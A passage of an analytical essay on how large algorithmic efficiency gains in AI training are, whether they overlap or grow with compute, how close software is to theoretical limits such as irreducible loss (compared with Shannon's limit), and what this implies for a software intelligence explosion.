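The size of the shortfall depends on the measurement method. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across many model sizes. In individual training runs, the modern Transformer's advantage over the early one was 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments on the smaller model, layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together gave a gain of 3.48, compared with 3.65 from multiplying their separate gains. The gains therefore probably overlap, but the overlap could be anywhere from slight to severe.

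A ceiling on the size of each improvement would limit total progress more tightly if improvements overlap. If each could at most double efficiency, ten improvements could multiply it by about a thousand, but only if their effects combined fully. If each kept only half its effect on a logarithmic scale, ten could multiply efficiency by at most 32.

#### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues also trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each family:

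loss = 1.9 + A · C^(−a),

where C is the number of operations in training. The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer gets more out of each increase in compute. Its gain was 7.9 where the loss was 3.4 above the constant, and 29 where it was 2.5 above. On these exponents, every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute roughly doubles the Transformer's gain.

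Extrapolating the curves gives a 77-fold gain at the amounts of compute that developers used in 2017. At 2023 amounts, the estimated gain is 352-fold, even for Transformers that followed an early, inefficient rule for choosing model size. A better rule, from the 2022 Chinchilla study, added a factor of 3.7, and all other changes added a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold. The Transformer and the better rule, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms.

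The 2023 figures are extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Changing the difference between the two exponents by up to a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to match the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations. The evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

Other estimates of the Transformer's gain vary widely too. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others, puts it between 3x and 46x. It also finds that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has halved every eight or nine months since 2012.

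The size of an improvement can grow after its discovery as developers use more compute. On the extrapolated curves, the Transformer's gain rose more than fourfold between 2017 and 2023 because developers kept spending more on compute. Scale also affects which improvements researchers notice. A test on a model with 50 million parameters would have shown sparse attention halving efficiency, so a team that could run only tests of that size would have recorded a failure. The AI agents that ran ten-minute training experiments probably missed gains of this kind.

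### The shape of the tail

In a January 2025 essay, which Josephson quotes, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds many compute-equivalent gains. He said that companies find small gains of about 1.2x frequently, medium ones of about 2x sometimes, and very large ones of about 10x every once in a while. Amodei is well placed to know this, but he published no data or counts with the statement.

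The published gains cover the same range. The table's figures for tokenizers (programs that cut text into pieces), training data and reasoning models are other researchers' estimates, which Gundlach and colleagues cite.

| Size of gain | Examples |
|---|---|
| Below 1.2 | Learning-rate schedules, newer activation function |
| 1.2 to 2 | Rotary embeddings, layer normalization, AdamW, tokenizers (1.68) |
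| 2 to 10 | Better training data (up to 3), Chinchilla rule (3.7 at 2023 compute) |
| 10 or more | Reasoning models (about 10), Transformer (at larger scales) |
| Estimates disagree | Mixture of experts (at most 2, or 7 to 11) |

To see what Amodei's description might imply, suppose that one improvement in ten at least doubles efficiency (a 100% increase) and one in a hundred multiplies it by at least 10 (a 900% increase). An increase nine times as large would then be ten times rarer, which corresponds to a Pareto distribution with a very heavy tail and an exponent of about 1.05.

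But the same description also fits a tail with a ceiling. Under that Pareto law, which has no ceiling, a gain known to be at least 10 would still be below 20 about 54% of the time. So a company that had found one or two gains of that size couldn't tell whether a gain of 100 was possible.

The published gains can't show whether improvement sizes have a ceiling or a heavy tail, either. There are only about a dozen, while detecting even a fairly near ceiling takes about 180 exceedances and recognising a heavy tail takes about 50. Researchers also chose to measure these algorithms because they were already famous, so large gains are over-represented and failures are almost absent.

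The apparent shape of the tail also changes with scale. In the gains that Sanderson and colleagues took from published results, the largest is several times the next largest, as expected from a heavy tail. In their tests on the smaller model, the two best gains are 1.84 and 1.87, which look like draws bunched below a ceiling near 2. Those tests did not include the Transformer, and sparse attention fell from near the top of the list to the bottom.

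Large errors in the estimates can also make a tail look heavy, because the largest figures on a list are often the ones with the largest upward errors. For mixture of experts, for example, Sanderson and colleagues got a figure of 11 by comparing the training time of two complete models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which differed in many other ways. Gundlach and colleagues relied mostly on comparisons at equal compute and estimated at most 2.

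The companies probably have a better sample. If they regularly find many such gains, as Amodei wrote, they may have hundreds of measurements against known baselines, along with records of the attempts that failed.

### A limit that belonged to the searcher

Anthropic asks its Claude models to speed up a program that trains an AI model. The company reports that the speed-up they achieved rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

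If the task stayed the same, a speed-up of 52 was possible all along, but the earlier models couldn't find it. Someone who had only the 2025 result might have concluded that a speed-up of three was about the most the program allowed. More attempts by the 2025 model would only have brought its best result closer to that model's own limit.

This is a single task, and the company measured its own models on it. The later models may also have had more time or computing power per attempt. Still, a 17-fold rise in less than a year is a strong reason not to assume that a plateau in automated research is a limit of the field itself.

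The task has a ceiling because a chip can perform only so many operations per second. If a program keeps the chip busy 1% of the time, better use of the chip can speed the program up at most 100 times. Going further would require training the model with fewer operations. Theoretical limits like this don't depend on how good the searchers are.

### Shannon's limit

The best-known ceiling of this kind is in communications. Radio signals pick up noise, so engineers add redundant bits that let the receiver correct errors. In 1948, Claude Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, a rate below which a suitable code can make errors as rare as desired and above which no code can. For a code that sends two bits for every bit of the message, this capacity sets a minimum energy per message bit.

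Sending bits without a code takes about nine times that minimum to keep errors to one in 100,000. By the 1980s, the codes used on space probes needed about 1.8 times the minimum. In 1993, Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, which needed about 1.17 times the minimum. Many specialists doubted the result until others reproduced it.

Turbo codes closed about three quarters of the remaining gap to Shannon's limit in one step. They cut the required energy by about a third, equal to roughly twelve years of progress at the rate of about 3.5% a year that codes had averaged since Shannon's proof. The improvement was still modest in absolute terms because the limit capped it. A calculation in 1992 could already show that no future code would cut the energy by more than about 45%, and after turbo codes the most that anyone could still save was about 15%.

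The model of rare draws near a ceiling doesn't describe how engineers reached the limit, because near-perfect codes are plentiful. Shannon's proof shows that very long codes chosen at random come close to capacity on average. But nobody could decode them, because a receiver would have to compare the signal with every possible message, and a 1,000-bit message has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. Turbo codes solved this by encoding the message twice, the second time in shuffled order. Two simple decoders then exchange estimates of the message until the estimates match.

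Robert Gallager invented a rival method, low-density parity-check codes, in the early 1960s, but the computers of the time were too slow for them, and most engineers forgot about them. Researchers returned to them in the 1990s, and by 2001 they had got within about 1% of Shannon's limit. That limit never changed, but the limit on what a receiver could practically decode kept rising as computers improved.

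### Irreducible loss

Language models have a theoretical limit too. No model can always predict the next word, because people could often have written several different words. The loss measures how badly a model predicts, and the part of the loss that no model can remove is called the irreducible loss. It is the constant 1.9 in the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted.

Their curve for the modern Transformer gives a loss of about 2.7 at 10²² operations. A model with that loss is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 or 15 equally likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). At the irreducible loss, it would be choosing among about seven, so on this metric no new algorithm could do more than roughly halve the model's uncertainty.

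The same limit on how well models can predict text still allows enormous compute-equivalent gains, which developers use to measure algorithms. With an exponent of 0.093, halving the distance to the irreducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute each time. A new algorithm that covered half the distance with no extra compute would therefore have a gain of 1,700, and the gain grows without limit as the loss approaches the irreducible loss.

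The compute needed to halve the distance to the limit depends heavily on how steep the curve is. The formula from the Chinchilla study implies about 90 times as much compute, compared with about 31,000 times for LSTMs.

#### How well anyone knows the floor

Nobody has measured the irreducible loss directly. Researchers estimate it by extending a fitted curve to infinite compute, much as statisticians estimate a ceiling from exceedances. Gundlach and colleagues allowed values between 1.3 and 2.2 and found a best fit close to 1.9 for all their model families. Their largest models had losses more than two units above this estimate. They list earlier estimates between 1.68 and 2.01 from different data sets. Two groups got 1.69 and 1.8 from much the same results.

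Some of this variation is real, because each collection of text has its own irreducible loss. But Gundlach and colleagues' models could use at most 128 tokens of context, and a model that can use the whole of a long document has more information for predicting the next word. Part of the fitted floor may therefore come from the short context window.

The irreducible loss also limits only how well a model predicts text. Josephson says his team measured gains by loss during the main phase of training and left out later training and techniques that let a model reason for longer. Developers can use both to improve a model's abilities without getting closer to the irreducible loss.

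### How far AI software is from its limits

The efficiency of AI software must have an upper limit for any fixed amount of hardware. The distance to that limit matters especially if AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software without new chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that there is no good reason to expect the first systems able to do this to be close to the limit.

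Forethought gives several reasons to think AI has room to improve. Humans are probably just the first species on Earth intelligent enough for science, and it would be a coincidence if they were also near the maximum. People vary widely in ability, and they still gain from larger populations and more specialisation. Training the first automated researchers will also probably take orders of magnitude more compute than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that much more efficient ways of learning exist.

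The argument from the brain is the strongest of these because the brain is a working example. The comparison is imperfect, though, because evolution shaped the brain for hundreds of millions of years before any individual began to learn, and estimates of how much computing it does are very uncertain. The argument also shows only that there is room to match the brain, so estimating the room beyond that requires other evidence.

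In the later paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Tom Davidson of Forethought tried to estimate how far AI could improve on the brain's efficiency. In a discussion of the paper, he said he had interviewed people about possible improvements, asked them to guess how large the gains would be, and had others review the answers. They considered, for example, that the brain trains on little data and has to satisfy biological constraints. He called the resulting limits especially speculative and agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than his model assumed.

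He also remarked that ten years of progress amounts to about a ten-billion-fold gain in efficiency. If the limits are that far off, there is room for enormous change. Critics in the same discussion objected that a detailed model can make such guesses look better supported than they are. The objection seems fair for the limits, because the size of the final result depends on them and no measurement constrains them.

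#### Returns to research

Forethought's other evidence is about how quickly research gets harder. It defines r as the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research doubles. If automated researchers do all the work on fixed hardware, doubling efficiency doubles how many of them can run. Each doubling then takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, the next would take 41 days and the one after that 55.

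Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that r is 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought's own best guess was that r is between 1 and 4 for AI software as a whole while hardware keeps growing. It expects r to fall to zero as software approaches its limit, but doesn't know how soon the fall will begin.

If the draws are independent and come from a Pareto distribution with exponent θ, the best of n draws grows like n^(1/θ), so r equals 1/θ. An r of 1.4 would mean an exponent of about 0.7, a tail so heavy that the distribution's mean is infinite. Kortum's estimates for the whole economy imply an r below 0.1. The difference is so large that independent draws from a fixed distribution probably can't explain AI progress on their own. Growing compute is an obvious possible explanation for the rest.

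All the historical estimates of r come from a time when researchers had more compute every year, so they could look for algorithms that work only at the new scale. With fixed hardware, those new opportunities would stop appearing. To allow for this, Forethought lowered its guess for r to between 0.5 and 2. Davidson has since written that r may well be below 1 already.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most past gains to changes whose value grows with compute, which strengthens the objection. Josephson reaches a similar conclusion and expects AI systems to speed up progress a lot only if they can easily find compute-dependent advances.

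Forethought replies that better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so researchers could run more of them on the same chips. It adds that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Josephson cites Davidson's related argument that algorithmic progress didn't slow as the world's largest training runs became fewer. He considers this a fair point but thinks that leading companies' "small" experiments, which use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, are large enough to reveal most compute-dependent gains. If he is right, fixed hardware would slow progress less at those companies than elsewhere.

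### Why a distant ceiling allows jumps

If the best possible software is ten times as efficient as today's, no single improvement can have a gain above 10. The table converts such limits into years of progress, assuming that the compute needed to reach a given performance keeps halving every eight and a half months, in line with *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

| Room left below the ceiling | Largest possible single improvement, in years of progress |
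|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.7 |
| 10 times | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 7 |
| 1 million times | 14 |
| 10 billion times | 24 |

AI Impacts defines a substantial discontinuity as one worth more than ten years of progress. At this rate, that would take a single gain of about 18,000-fold. A ceiling would rule out such a jump only if it were closer than that, as Shannon's limit ruled out a large saving after 1993. Gundlach and colleagues estimate slower algorithmic progress, about 2.1 times a year, which would lower the threshold to about 1,700-fold.

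A large gain can be possible but very unlikely. The largest gain at introduction in any of these studies is the Transformer's, which one estimate puts at a factor of 50, or about four years of progress. If gains follow the illustrative Pareto law with an exponent of 1.05, a gain of 1,000 would occur about once in 14,000 improvements. A ceiling of a million would hardly change that rate, but a ceiling of 500 would rule out such a gain.

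A field that finds a few hundred improvements a year would take decades to find one worth seven years of progress. If AI systems found tens of thousands a year, they could find one that large within months. A ceiling a million times above today's efficiency would not prevent this.
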